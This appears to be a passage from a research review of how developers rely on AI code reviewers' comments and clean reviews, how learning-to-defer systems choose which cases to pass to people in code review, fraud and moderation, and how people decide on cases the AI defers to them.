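Suppose catching a certain bug now would save two hours of work later, checking the comment takes 15 minutes, and a false alarm does another 20 minutes' worth of damage. If the AI assigns the bug a 60% probability, the comment is worth 72 − 15 − 8 = 49 minutes, so the AI should post it. At 20%, the comment is worth 24 − 15 − 16 = −7 minutes, so the AI should leave it out. The break-even point is 25%. The AI should also leave out a comment that is certainly correct if it would save only ten minutes, because checking it takes 15.

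A clean review can leave out suspicions that are worth checking. In the 20% case, checking would take 15 minutes and save 24 on average, and the rule excludes the suspicion only because false alarms do extra damage. If the AI left out 50 suspicions like this, about ten would be real bugs.

The rule also doesn't account for how carefully developers read code the AI hasn't commented on. If they read it as carefully as before, they may find some of those ten bugs themselves. If they skip it, omitting a comment is more likely to let a bug through, so the AI should post comments it is less sure of.

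OpenAI deliberately put precision, or PPV, ahead of recall, the share of real faults that the AI comments on. Designers of cockpit alerts usually do the reverse. Trębacz and colleagues argue that developers will bypass a noisy tool, so it is worth losing some recall to earn their trust. Giving the model access to the whole project and letting it run code improved both precision and recall.

In Meyer's terms, a higher threshold justifies more compliance and less reliance. But some laboratory experiments suggest that false alarms also weaken trust in silence. If so, removing false alarms could make developers rely more on clean reviews just as those reviews become less informative.

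Ranking may avoid part of this trade-off. In Yang and colleagues' tests, 89% of the bugs that agents found were among their first three findings. Prompts that encouraged agents to explore more widely improved detection by up to 5.8% and raised costs by 10%. A team could therefore ask for a longer list and read only the top when time is short.

According to OpenAI, its reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests that Codex had written entirely. Authors changed the code in response to 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of comments on pull requests written by people. Over 80% of reactions to the reviewer's comments were positive. These are all OpenAI's figures for its own product. The other 64% of Codex's pull requests received no comments, and OpenAI does not say how many of those contained bugs, so the NPV can't be calculated from these figures.

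Trębacz and colleagues call over-reliance a serious risk and warn that teams could treat a clean review as a guarantee of safety. In the talk, Trębacz says people are already starting to depend on the review and may assume code is safe to deploy once it gets a thumbs-up. OpenAI watches for this by tracking how many problems get past the review. It reports that fewer merged changes now need bug fixes later, but this doesn't show that people are still checking, because an AI that catches more bugs could reduce later fixes even while human reviewers become less careful.

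### How often developers act on comments

Independent studies have found very different rates of compliance. *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (Lin, Liang and colleagues, 2026) studied CodeRabbit, a popular AI reviewer, using 31,073 pairs of comments and developer replies from 239 GitHub projects. Developers accepted 36.4% of the comments and rejected 56.3%. The other 7.3% started a discussion with colleagues.

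Developers considered the comment invalid in 58% of rejections, most often because the problem didn't exist. In the other 42%, the suggestion was valid but didn't suit them, for example because they had deliberately chosen a crude solution for a prototype. Developers therefore rejected more than half of all comments but judged only about a third invalid. A team that used the acceptance rate as the reviewer's PPV would underestimate it considerably.

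The sample also includes only comments that drew a reply, fewer than one in ten of the 332,693 that CodeRabbit had posted in these projects. It therefore leaves out developers who fixed the code without replying and those who ignored the comment. Lin and colleagues used a language model to classify nearly all the replies, after checking on a sample that its classifications largely agreed with people's.

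Sun, Kuang and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?*, looked at changes to the code instead of replies. They studied 16 review tools that run automatically on GitHub, four of which had enough comments for this part of the analysis. A language model judged whether each comment made a specific suggestion and whether later changes to the same file carried it out. Developers addressed between 0.9% and 19.2% of AI comments, depending on the tool, and 60% of human comments in the same projects over the same period.

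About 40% of the comments from the most widely used AI tool were summaries, praise or vague advice, which gave developers nothing to act on. Among comments with a specific suggestion, the rates are about 1% to 25% for the AI tools and 75% for people. The tools date from early 2025 or before, so the gap may be smaller now.

A third study, *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026), counted a comment as useful if someone marked its thread as resolved on GitHub or said they had fixed the problem. By this measure, 71% of comments from Copilot, Cursor and Codex were useful. But people can also mark a thread as resolved to clear away a comment they disagree with. The study's dates are also unclear, because the stated cutoff for pull requests is December 2023, a year before one of the tools in the study was released.

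| Source | What counts as acting on a comment | Which comments | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trębacz and colleagues | The author changes the code | OpenAI's reviewer, on code written by people | 53% |
| Lin and colleagues | The developer's reply accepts the suggestion | CodeRabbit comments that drew a reply | 36% |
| Sun and colleagues | A later change to the file carries it out | Four GitHub tools, English comments on merged changes | 1–19% |
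| Cynthia and colleagues | A person resolves the thread or reports a fix | Copilot, Cursor and Codex | 71% |

The table shows that a compliance rate means little unless readers know how compliance was defined. It can't show which reviewer is best, because the tools and projects also differ.

### Why a code change is an imperfect measure

Suppose two teams each receive 100 comments, 60 of them correct, and each changes the code in response to 50 of them. The first team acts on 50 correct comments, while the second acts on 30 correct comments and 20 wrong ones. Both have a compliance rate of 50%, but the second team has left 30 real problems in place and may have introduced new ones.

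This second kind of harm is easy to overlook if we count only the time a false alarm wastes. In *False positive identification rate*, a post in a discussion on the Linux news site LWN, iabervon (2026) pointed out that an AI reviewer could catch half the bugs and still make the code worse if its convincing mistakes led developers to add more bugs than it caught. Another reader thought the worry was overblown because they had not yet seen the tool under discussion firmly recommend a fix for a bug that didn't exist. Neither offered data. To settle the question, someone would have to judge whether each comment was correct, regardless of how the developer responded.

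Developers can also be wrong to reject a comment. Trębacz needed an hour to confirm a correct comment, which is longer than many developers would spend. If a developer had quickly dismissed it, a study of replies would have counted the dismissal as evidence of a false alarm.

Whether developers act on a comment depends on how easy it is to address as well as how accurate it is. Cynthia and colleagues found that the best predictor of whether developers would resolve a comment was whether it included a ready-made code suggestion. OpenAI says that code authors often use its AI coding agent, Codex, to address its AI reviewer's comments. When they do, a code change doesn't show that a person judged the comment.

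Compliance in Meyer's sense also includes attention, so a developer who checks an AI comment carefully and rejects it has responded to the flag, even though the code stays the same. Developers appear to give AI comments a good deal of attention. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, surveyed developers at a large software company. Of the 1,202 who answered a question about AI comments on changes they reviewed, 89% said they checked whether the comments were valid or relevant, and 4% said they mostly ignored them.

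*AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) describes a randomised trial at Meta in late 2024 in which reviews took longer when reviewers could see AI-written fixes for the problems they had raised. Engineers felt obliged to check the fixes. The slowdown disappeared once Meta collapsed the fixes on the reviewer's screen.

### Whether reviewers look less at uncommented code

The most direct experiment is by Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*. They planted 48 faults in 12 small programs, ranging from misleading documentation to logic errors, and asked 29 experienced developers to review them. The developers did 24 reviews from scratch, 24 starting from a review written by ChatGPT, and 24 starting from a list of all the planted faults, which the researchers presented as AI-generated.

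ChatGPT's reviews contained 42% of the planted faults on average. Developers who started from these reviews ended up with a median of 50%, the same as developers without help. If they had also found half of the faults that ChatGPT missed, their total would have been about 71%.

This suggests that the AI's comments led developers to overlook other faults, but it overstates the loss. ChatGPT probably caught the easier faults, so people working alone might have found fewer than half of the ones it missed. A fair test would compare how often developers with and without the AI review found the faults that ChatGPT missed. The experiment was also small, and its statistical model is compatible with the AI review either halving or doubling the odds of finding a planted fault.

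Developers without help commented on 484 different lines in total, compared with 371 for those who started from ChatGPT's reviews. With ChatGPT's help, developers reported more problems per review, 11.8 against 7.7, but they added only about 4.7 of these themselves. The extra problems tended to be minor.

Even so, the developers may not have trusted the AI's silence. They could have put so much effort into its comments that they had less left for the rest of the code. Two results favour this explanation. Developers with an AI review were no more confident in their final review than those without one, and they saved no time, though they might have if they had believed the uncommented code was safe. The experiment on AI image labels also left it unclear whether participants trusted the AI's silence or were just distracted.

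Tufano and colleagues suggest showing the AI's review only after the person has submitted their own. This protects against both problems, because the person reviews the code without knowing which lines the AI commented on. Newman and colleagues recommend that developers work through an AI review before they submit a change. That could save reviewers time, but the AI's objections would always be resolved before reviewers saw the change, and they might come to see a lack of further comments as normal.

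### What a clean review is worth

Yang and colleagues tested how often AI reviewers miss known bugs, using 1,000 pull requests from open-source projects that had each introduced a bug people later confirmed and fixed. The best agent, which used Claude Opus 5, identified 71.9% of the bugs in its first five findings, compared with 47.7% for a model from five months earlier. Detection was up to 25.5% lower on 800 further cases from two large private projects, where more of the bugs required knowledge of the wider program.

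These figures measure misses, not how far a developer can trust a clean review. Every pull request in the test contained a bug, so the results can't be used to calculate what share of clean reviews are correct. Reviews that missed the known bug usually weren't clean either, because the agent had reported something else. The Opus 5 agent listed about six findings per review, and an agent that reports so many rarely gives a clean review.

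Agents were less likely to catch a bug in a large change, or one that was not visible in the changed lines themselves, so a clean review is weaker evidence in those cases. Newman and colleagues' interviewees more often used AI to help them understand a change when it was large or in unfamiliar code. Developers may therefore be most tempted to rely on a clean review when a change is large, even though the review is then more likely to have missed a bug.

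Reliance could also reduce the benefit of having both a person and an AI review the code. The public test was designed so that human reviewers had caught half of its bugs before the changes were merged. Yang and colleagues calculate that combining these catches with the best agent's would cover 82.1% of the bugs. But those reviewers were working as they normally did, without seeing the agent's findings. If they had stopped looking for bugs the agent missed, the total would have fallen to the agent's own 71.9%.

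Almost no research measures whether developers do this. No published experiment seems to have compared what reviewers find when they see a clean AI review with what other reviewers find in the same code without one. The closest is *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues, 2026), in which 34 participants judged nine short code changes, some with only an "accept" or "reject" recommendation from an AI and others with comments as well. An "accept" with no comments resembles a clean review.

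Participants trusted a recommendation least, and agreed with it least often, when it came on its own. They agreed most often, in 89% of cases, when it came with comments but without more detailed explanations. These rates combine agreement with "accept" recommendations, which is reliance, and agreement with "reject" recommendations, which is compliance. Nobody reviewed the code without a recommendation, so the study has no baseline. An error in how the researchers shuffled the tasks also left the conditions unevenly matched.

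Some of Newman and colleagues' interviewees trusted AI to clear up many defects and said this let them concentrate on design with less worry. That is reliance as Meyer defined it, and it may be a sensible use of their time. In the survey, 47% of developers said their reviews more often fell short of the thoroughness they wanted than before AI-assisted coding, while 19% said this happened less often. But they also had more and larger changes to review, which could explain the difference even if they placed no trust in clean reviews.

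### How to measure reliance on a clean review

Researchers could measure reliance with seeded defects, which are faults planted in code to see who finds them. Tufano and colleagues planted faults, but every review they supplied contained comments. To test clean reviews, researchers would plant faults in changes on which the AI has made no comment, then randomly assign reviewers to different versions of the same change.

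| What the reviewer sees | What it helps to measure |
|---|---|
| The change, with a statement that no AI has reviewed it | The unaided baseline |
| The change, with "AI review complete, no comments" | Reliance on a clean review |
| The change, with AI comments on harmless code elsewhere | Distraction and reliance together |

Reliance is then the share of planted faults that people find in the first version minus the share they find in the second. If those shares are 50% and 35%, reliance is 15 percentage points. If people find fewer faults only in the third version, the comments are probably distracting them. A fourth group could see no message but know that the AI normally reviews every change. This would show whether an explicit all-clear makes people less careful than silence does.

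The faults should be ones that a real AI reviewer has missed, since its silence about obvious errors would not be believable. Yang and colleagues' method could supply them, because it traces real bugs back to the changes that introduced them. Most of the changes should contain no planted fault, or participants will learn to expect one in every change. The study would also need to be much larger than Tufano and colleagues'. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 50% to 35%, researchers would need about 170 reviews of faulty changes in each group, and more if each person does several.

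The number of faults reviewers find doesn't show how they looked for them. Software can record which files a reviewer opens and for how long, as it did in Tufano and colleagues' experiment. Eye tracking could show whether the reviewer reads the lines the AI didn't comment on. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), an eye-tracking study of how people review code labelled as AI-written, cites earlier research in which people who looked longer at buggy code found more bugs.

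A company could also run a trial on its everyday work without planting faults. The AI would review every change, but for a random half, the human reviewer would see its results only after submitting their own review. Among the changes in which the AI found nothing, the company could then compare the two halves by how long people spent on each change and how many real problems they raised. If people raised fewer problems when they knew the AI had found nothing, the difference would measure reliance. Faults that both the AI and the person missed would not be counted until they caused trouble, so planted faults would still be useful, provided something stopped them from reaching the finished program.

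The same trial could test OpenAI's choice of precision over recall. Developers can instruct an AI reviewer to report either everything it suspects or only serious and certain problems. One group of teams could work with the noisy setting for a few weeks and another with the quiet one. Both groups would then review the same code changes, which would contain planted faults but no AI comments. If the teams accustomed to fewer false alarms found fewer faults, the quieter reviews would have made them trust silence more.

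A trial should also test whether developers rely less on a clean review when the agent is more likely to have missed a bug. Agents miss more bugs in large changes, so researchers should plant faults in both small and large changes and see whether reviewers keep checking the large ones after a clean review.

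## How systems decide which cases to pass to a person

An AI code reviewer that finds no problems gives the same clean review whether a change was easy to check or too large to check well. A system that can abstain may instead withhold judgement on the large change and hand it to a person, which is called deferral. The rule for choosing which cases to defer also determines what people can infer when a case reaches them and when it doesn't.

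### Chow's rule

The oldest rule of this kind comes from C. K. Chow, who in 1970 studied the trade-off between a system's accuracy and how often it refuses to answer. Suppose a wrong answer costs 1, a right answer costs nothing, and abstaining costs a fixed amount c. If the system gives its likeliest answer a probability of p, answering costs 1 − p on average. Abstaining is cheaper when c is less than that:

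Abstain if the highest class probability < 1 − c

Mozannar and Sontag (2020) say in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* that a system should predict only if its confidence is at least 1 − c, where c is the penalty for abstaining. With a penalty of 0.2, the system should be at least 80% confident.

When there are only two possible answers, Chow's rule produces two thresholds. With c at 0.2, a fraud system would clear payments with less than a 20% chance of fraud, block those above 80% and abstain in between. If c is 0.5 or more, the system never abstains, because one of the two answers always has a probability of at least 50%.

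The thresholds move when one kind of error does more harm than the other. Suppose acting needlessly does 1 unit of harm, missing a hazard does 20 and abstaining does 0.5. The system should clear a case only if the chance of a hazard is below 2.5%, and act only if it is above 50%. A system that could not abstain would switch from clearing to acting at just under 5%.

### Coverage and selective risk

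Selective prediction is any design in which a model answers only when a confidence rule allows it. Researchers describe such a system by its coverage, which is the share of cases it answers, and its selective risk, which is its error rate on those cases.

Coverage = cases answered / all cases

Selective risk = errors on answered cases / cases answered

The table shows a hypothetical classifier that chooses between two answers on 1,000 cases. The last column is its errors plus a penalty of 0.2 for each case on which it abstains.

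| Minimum confidence | Cases answered | Errors | Coverage | Selective risk | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 125 | 100% | 12.5% | 125 |
| 60% | 900 | 80 | 90% | 8.9% | 100 |
| 80% | 750 | 35 | 75% | 4.7% | 85 |
| 95% | 500 | 10 | 50% | 2.0% | 110 |

Raising the minimum confidence reduces both coverage and risk, so neither figure is enough to choose the best minimum. Chow's rule calculates it from the penalty assigned to abstaining. A penalty of 0.2 gives a minimum of 80%, and a penalty of 0.05 gives 95%. Other designers start from a limit on how often the system may abstain. A team that can review only 250 of the 1,000 cases would also choose 80%.

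All of this assumes that the model's confidence is accurate. If the model is right only 60% of the time when its confidence is 80%, then under Chow's rule it will answer many cases that it should pass to a person.

A system can also have a low selective risk and still do badly overall, because selective risk leaves out errors on the cases passed to people. In the last row, the model answers the easier half and makes 10 errors. If people get 30% of the other 500 cases wrong, they add 150 errors. The total is then 160, more than the 125 the model would have made alone.

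### Counting the person's errors

Learning to defer addresses this by including the person in the calculation. Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, trace the idea to a 2018 paper by Madras and colleagues, who objected that confidence-based rules take no account of how well the person performs. The new objective, called the system loss, charges each case to whoever decides it:

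System loss = model's errors on the cases it keeps + person's errors on the cases it passes

To minimise this loss, the system should pass a case when the person is more likely than the model to be right. It therefore needs to estimate both probabilities for every case.

| | Model right | Person right | Expected cost if kept | Expected cost if passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First case | 70% | 60% | 0.30 | 0.40 + person's time |
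| Second case | 90% | 98% | 0.10 | 0.02 + person's time |

The system should keep the first case, although the model is unsure, because the person would probably do worse. It should pass the second if the person's time is valued at less than 0.08. A rule that passes only cases where the model is less than 80% confident would get both wrong. Moving the threshold can't fix this, because any threshold high enough to pass the second case, where the model is 90% confident, would also pass the first.

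A person may outperform a confident model because they have information it lacks. A fraud analyst, for example, can phone the customer. But, as Mozannar and Sontag point out, the system has to identify, without access to this information, the cases where it would help.

A person's time has to be priced in the same units as errors. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) defines the penalty for passing a case as a multiple of the expert's error plus a fixed fee. If an error costs a bank £50 and a review takes three minutes of an analyst's time at £40 an hour, the fee is £2, or 0.04 of an error, and the bank should pass the second case to the analyst. If the review took ten minutes, the fee would be 0.13 of an error and the bank should let the model decide.

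### Why training needs a substitute loss

Engineers train a neural network by repeatedly adjusting its internal settings in whatever direction reduces its loss. The system loss counts errors, so it changes only when an adjustment flips a decision. Most tiny adjustments flip none, so the loss doesn't show engineers which direction to take. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) describes minimising such a loss directly as computationally intractable for most types of model.

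Researchers instead use a surrogate, a smoother loss that is easier to minimise. They want the surrogate to be consistent. *Who Should Predict?* (2023) defines a surrogate as consistent if minimising it over all possible functions also minimises the original loss.

Mozannar and Sontag built a consistent surrogate by treating "defer" as one more class. A model that sorts photographs into ten categories gets an eleventh output, and the eleven scores add up to 1. For each training case:

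Surrogate loss = −log(score of the correct class) − R × log(score of "defer")

R is 1 if the person answered that case correctly and 0 if not. When the person was wrong, only the first term remains, and the model trains on the case in the ordinary way. When the person was right, training also raises the score for deferring.

With enough data and a flexible enough model, each score approaches a probability divided by 1 + P(person right). The numerator is the chance that the class is correct for a class score, and the chance that the person is right for the "defer" score. With two classes, the first case above would give scores of 0.44 and 0.19 for the classes and 0.38 for "defer", so the model answers. The second would give 0.45, 0.05 and 0.49, so it defers. These scores don't include the cost of the person's time, but engineers can add it to the loss.

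A simpler approach is to train the model on its own, train a second model to predict when the person will be right, and compare the two. Mozannar and Sontag acknowledge that this is also consistent, but argue for training both parts together because a model with limited capacity can then concentrate on the cases the person handles badly. Alves and colleagues see that specialisation as a weakness in practice. If staff are away, the model has to decide cases it never properly learned to handle. Their objection is persuasive for fraud and moderation teams, whose capacity changes from day to day.

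Mozannar and Sontag compared the two approaches on small photographs of things such as cats and horses. They simulated a person by sampling from real annotators' answers, which were right about 95.2% of the time. Their method got 96.3% of the images right, against 95.1% for separate training, but it passed 48% of the images to the simulated person, against 21%. It prevented about 4 errors for every 100 extra images it passed. Separate training, as tested, would have been the better choice if having a person label those 100 images was worse than making 4 more errors.

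Joint training had a clearer advantage when data were scarce. With 2,000 training images and a simulated expert who knew five of the ten categories perfectly and guessed at the rest, it reached 70.1% accuracy against 62.3%.

### Teams, workloads and advice

Later research has extended the method from one person to a team of experts, each of which can be a person or another model. Each case should go to the expert with the lowest expected loss. *Principled Approaches for Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts* (2023) provides surrogate loss functions for learning the model's predictions and the choice of expert together. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* also covers organisations that already have a trained model and only need to learn where to send cases.

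On its own, that rule would send every case to the best analyst. A penalty for using each person's time discourages this, but Alves and colleagues argue that a fixed penalty can't account for staff who work different shifts or take days off. Their method takes each person's daily limit as given and searches for the best way to divide the whole batch of cases within those limits.

Assigning cases one at a time can produce fewer correct decisions than considering the whole batch. Suppose two analysts, Ana and Ben, each have time for one case. On the first case, Ana has a 95% chance of being right and Ben has a 94% chance. On the second, Ana has a 90% chance and Ben has a 60% chance. A system that assigns cases one at a time gives the first to Ana and leaves the second to Ben, for an expected 1.55 correct decisions. Giving Ben the first case and Ana the second raises that to 1.84.

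*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) criticises earlier methods for assuming that a person's performance never changes, and models it as varying with workload as people tire. If an analyst is 98% likely to be right on a case in the morning but only 89% likely after a hundred others, a model that is 90% likely to be right should pass the case on in the morning but keep it later. In the paper's own benchmark, deferral still beat both the model alone and people alone at every level of coverage between the two extremes.

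In two recent papers, the system can send advice along with the case. *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (2026) makes AI guidance optional whenever a case goes to a human expert. On a set of medical images annotated by human experts, the method's accuracy exceeded a baseline of 92.3%, and ordinary two-stage deferral did worse. The human annotations make this useful evidence, because much of the field tests its methods on simulated experts, but the paper describes the dataset as moderate in size.

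*Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that chooses both an expert and a source of information for that expert, with a fee for each. An expert who would be a poor choice without help can become the best choice if the right information corrects their mistakes for a low enough fee.

Montreuil and colleagues also show how a plausible surrogate loss can go wrong. Suppose one expert has an expected cost of 0.10 without advice and 0.90 with it, while another has a cost of 0.20 either way. The system should choose the first expert and send no advice. If engineers multiply a loss for choosing the expert by a loss for choosing the advice, training can favour the second expert, because the first expert's high cost with advice counts against them even though the system should not send it. Montreuil and colleagues propose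 a loss that avoids this problem. Their theory still treats each expert as a fixed function of the case and the advice, so it doesn't account for a person who stops trusting the advice after it has misled them.

### Fraud review with simulated analysts

Researchers need each person's decisions on many cases to train and test these methods, but such records are rare. *FiFAR* (Alves, Sampaio and colleagues, 2023) therefore provides an artificial dataset for fraud review, with a million synthetic bank account applications based on anonymised real ones, and the decisions of 50 simulated analysts. Each analyst's chance of error depends on the details of the application and, for most analysts, on the model's score.

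In the simplest system they tested, the model ranks each batch of applications by risk and declines the top 5%. The next riskiest go to randomly chosen analysts until the analysts reach their limits, and the bank accepts the rest. The more complex versions predict how likely each analyst is to make a mistake on each application and use those predictions to assign the work.

Each missed fraud adds 1 to the loss and each wrongly declined customer adds about a nineteenth of that, so lower is better. The model alone scored 918. The ranges below cover different batch sizes and workloads and, for the mixed team, absences and individual limits. The last column shows the version that optimises the whole batch.

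| Simulated team | Random assignment | Assignment by predicted error |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed | 746–768 | 765–789 |
| Standard analysts | 731–742 | 773–788 |
| Analysts strongly swayed by the model's score | 813–816 | 783–810 |
| Analysts who use few details | 752–766 | 737–755 |
| Analysts who wrongly reject more older applicants | 712–736 | 682–714 |

Passing cases to a mixed team cut the loss by 16–19%. Predicting individual analysts' errors gave worse results for the mixed and standard teams but better results for the other three. The researchers suggest that the training data contained too few frauds to estimate each analyst's errors well, and that the other three types of analyst were easier to predict. A complex deferral rule may therefore perform worse than a simple one if it uses poor estimates of what people can do.

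Analysts who were strongly swayed by the model's score helped the least. Under random assignment they reduced the loss by only about 11%, although the researchers had given all the groups similar overall error rates. Their mistakes presumably overlapped more with the model's, and passing a case to a person gains little if that person repeats the system's low-confidence judgement.

Extra capacity also made little difference. When the mixed team could take up to half of each batch instead of a fifth, the average loss under random assignment fell only from about 757 to 754. The additional applications had lower risk scores, so they included fewer frauds for analysts to catch and more honest customers to decline by mistake.

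The 2024 follow-up by Alves and colleagues tested a system with nine simulated analysts. The system learned from only one analyst's decision per case, which is closer to the records a real bank would have. Across six settings with different alert rates and error costs, its average misclassification cost was 8.4% lower than that of the comparison methods. But the researchers made the system divide the alerts roughly equally among the nine analysts and the model, so people decided about nine in ten. The result is therefore about who should get each alert and doesn't establish how many the model should keep.

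Both studies begin after a model has screened the applications. The bank automatically accepts applications that raise no alert, so no deferral rule considers them. If the first model misses a fraud, even a perfect rule for assigning alerts won't send it to an analyst.

### Moderation with a queue

A deferred post may have to wait for a moderator, and people can keep viewing it while it waits. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, cite Facebook figures from 2023 of 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, or about four million posts per reviewer each month. They model moderation as three decisions by the AI. When a post arrives, the AI provisionally leaves it up or removes it, and decides whether to add it to the review queue. When a moderator is free, the AI picks the next post for them to review, and the moderator reverses the provisional decision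 if it was wrong.

Platforms typically send a post to human review when its estimated harm falls between two fixed thresholds. Lykouris and Weng object that this ignores how much similar posts differ from one another. One type of post might always do 0.1 units of harm per hour. Reviewing these borderline posts achieves nothing, because the AI can remove them all without making a mistake. Posts of another type might do 5 units of harm per hour in 20% of cases and 3 units of good in the other 80%. The AI leaves these up because they are clearly beneficial on average, but the harmful ones do 1 unit of harm per hour when averaged over all posts of that type, so a moderator's time is better spent on them.

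Fixed thresholds also stay the same when the queue is long. Under the alternative rule, the AI adds a post to the queue if:

weight × avoidable harm per hour × hours the post will be viewed ≥ number of similar posts waiting

If people view posts of the second type for 500 hours and the weight is 0.02, the left side is 0.02 × 1 × 500 = 10. The AI passes these posts to moderators until more than ten are waiting. A larger weight would allow a longer queue.

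Lykouris and Weng tested the rule in a simulation where posts arrived faster than moderators could review them and the number of moderators dropped from nine to two for the last fifth of each cycle. They measured how much more harm each rule allowed than an idealised benchmark with limited reviewing capacity. Their rule stayed close to the benchmark however long people kept viewing posts, while the gap for rules that ignored the queue generally grew in proportion to that time.

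The AI also learns only from the posts moderators review, much as a fraud model learns from the payments a bank investigates. In a second simulation, 95% of one type of post was harmful. A version of the system that chose posts only by the immediate benefit of reviewing them never sent any of this type to a moderator, so it never learned that most were harmful. The proposed solution is to occasionally send a post for review because its label would be informative, with no more than one such post waiting at a time.

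Their model assumes that moderators are always right, which removes the reason for learning to defer. Real reviewers make many mistakes, as Amarasinghe and colleagues' fraud analysts did. FiFAR allows for such mistakes, but it gives each person a fixed limit per batch and lacks this model's realistic queue. A platform would need to account for both human error and queues, particularly if a long queue makes moderators hurry.

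A deferral rule can also change who suffers from the errors. Mozannar and Sontag tested several rules on 24,783 tweets, with simulated moderators. The classifier's rate of wrongly flagging harmless tweets was 22.6 percentage points higher for tweets in African-American English than for other tweets. The gap was 3 points for a moderator designed to be equally accurate on both groups. When a rule based on comparing confidence divided the tweets between the classifier and this moderator, the gap rose to 44.9 points. This could happen if the rule passed one group's harmless tweets to the moderator and left more of the other group's to the classifier.

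### Deferral as a flag and a silence

An ordinary flag is a claim about the case, such as "this payment is probably fraudulent". A deferral is a flag about the machine, indicating that a person needs to decide the case but not whether the hazard is present. A person therefore complies with a deferral by examining the evidence afresh and making a decision, and relies on the system by not checking the cases it decided itself.

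The alarm measures still apply if the hazard is defined as an error by the model. In the invented example with a minimum confidence of 80%, the classifier passed 250 cases to a person and would have got 90 of them wrong, so the PPV of its deferrals was 36%. It kept 750 cases and got 35 wrong, so the NPV was 95.3%. The selective risk is 100% minus the NPV, or 4.7%, and a manager needs this figure to decide whether to check the kept cases.

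Learning to defer compares the model with the person and passes a case when the person would do better. The system can therefore keep a case even when the model is not confident about it. In the first worked case, the model has a 30% chance of being wrong, but the system keeps the case because the person would be wrong 40% of the time. Asking that person to check it would not help, though a more skilled colleague might be worth consulting.

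Whether an analyst can infer anything about a case from its deferral depends on the rule behind it. Suppose 1% of payments are fraudulent and a bank uses Chow's rule with c at 0.2. A deferred payment then has at least a 20% chance of being fraudulent, 20 times the average, so an analyst who knows the rule has good reason to be suspicious before opening the file. Under learning to defer, the analyst would see the same message, "this case needs you", but the model might give the payment a 90% chance of being genuine and defer it only because this analyst is especially good with such payments.

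The length of the review queue can also affect the decision. Under Lykouris and Weng's rule, the AI might pass a post to a moderator when the queue is short but keep an identical post when the queue is long. A person who sees that the AI kept a post can't tell whether it needed no review or the queue had no room for it.

Compliance with a deferral is harder to measure than compliance with an alarm, because a deferral recommends no particular action. An analyst who approves most deferred payments may have checked each one carefully or only glanced at it, so the approval rate doesn't show whether the analyst reconsidered the cases. Researchers would need to measure the time people spend on deferred cases, the evidence they look at and their accuracy, then compare these with how people handle the same cases without AI. If the system also gives advice, researchers would need to separate its effect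 from that of the deferral.

Reliance on the kept cases is usually an organisational choice, and random audits can test whether it is justified.

Learning to defer usually estimates a person's accuracy from past decisions and assumes that a deferral won't change it. That assumption failed for the clinicians in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025). Even a modest change can make the rule wrong. In the second worked case, if telling the person that the AI has deferred lowers their chance of being right from 98% to 89%, the model should have kept the case, even if the person's time were free.

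## How people decide when the AI passes a case to them

Researchers usually test deferral rules on old cases that a person and a model have judged separately. They let the rule choose whose answer to use on each case, then count the errors. This method assumes neutral abstention, meaning that a person who knows the AI has abstained decides as they would with no AI at all. For example, a doctor who got 80% of certain scans right working alone would also get 80% of them right after a deferral. The assumption is convenient because researchers can test any number of rules on one set of records. But a doctor might look harder at a scan that the AI could not judge, or take the deferral as a hint that nothing is wrong.

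### Telling people that the AI deferred

In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) tested the assumption with photographs from motion-triggered camera traps in the Serengeti. About seven in ten contain no animal, because heat or wind triggered the camera. An AI sorted the images into "animal" and "no animal" and deferred when its score fell in a middle band. The researchers chose the band using labels from volunteers who had worked without AI, so their rule depended on the neutral-abstention assumption. The AI deferred on about 1% of images. It was right on 97.8% of the images it kept and 57.7% of those it deferred.

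The researchers then showed 198 people 80 deferred images each. Some images came with a notice that the AI had deferred, some with its prediction, some with both and some with neither. They picked the images so that the AI's prediction was right exactly half the time. The table gives the share of images people judged correctly. The two approximate figures follow from averages in the paper.

| | No prediction | Prediction shown |
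|---|---|---|
| No deferral notice | 58.4% | About 56.5% |
| Deferral notice | 61.9% | About 59% |

On average, telling people that the AI had deferred raised their accuracy by 3 percentage points, and showing them its prediction lowered it by 2.4. Both effects were statistically significant. People did best when they knew that the AI had deferred but didn't see its prediction.

Showing the prediction did harm because people and the AI struggled with the same images. Without any message, people agreed with 69.6% of the AI's correct predictions but only 44.9% of its wrong ones, so more people could be swayed by a wrong prediction than by a correct one. Showing the prediction on its own raised accuracy by 5.1 points where the AI was right and lowered it by 8.7 points where it was wrong.

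The harm therefore depends on how often the AI is wrong when it defers. If these two effects stayed the same on the images the AI actually deferred, where it was right 57.7% of the time, showing its prediction would lower accuracy by only about 0.7 points. If it were right more than 63% of the time, showing the prediction would raise accuracy.

The benefit of the notice is harder to interpret. Bondi and colleagues believe people inferred that the deferred images were difficult and concentrated harder, but they did not measure how long people spent on them. Their comparison also lacks a group that worked without AI. Every participant saw all four formats, and nobody told them that the AI had deferred on every image. They may have assumed that an image with no message was easy and looked at it less carefully. Part of the 3.5-point gap between the notice and no message could then exist because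 silence worsened performance rather than because the notice improved it.

The researchers doubt the same pattern would hold for other images, other uses of AI or people with more expertise. Two wildlife experts who took the survey also did better with the notice, but two people are too few to settle the question.

### Withholding some predictions from clinicians

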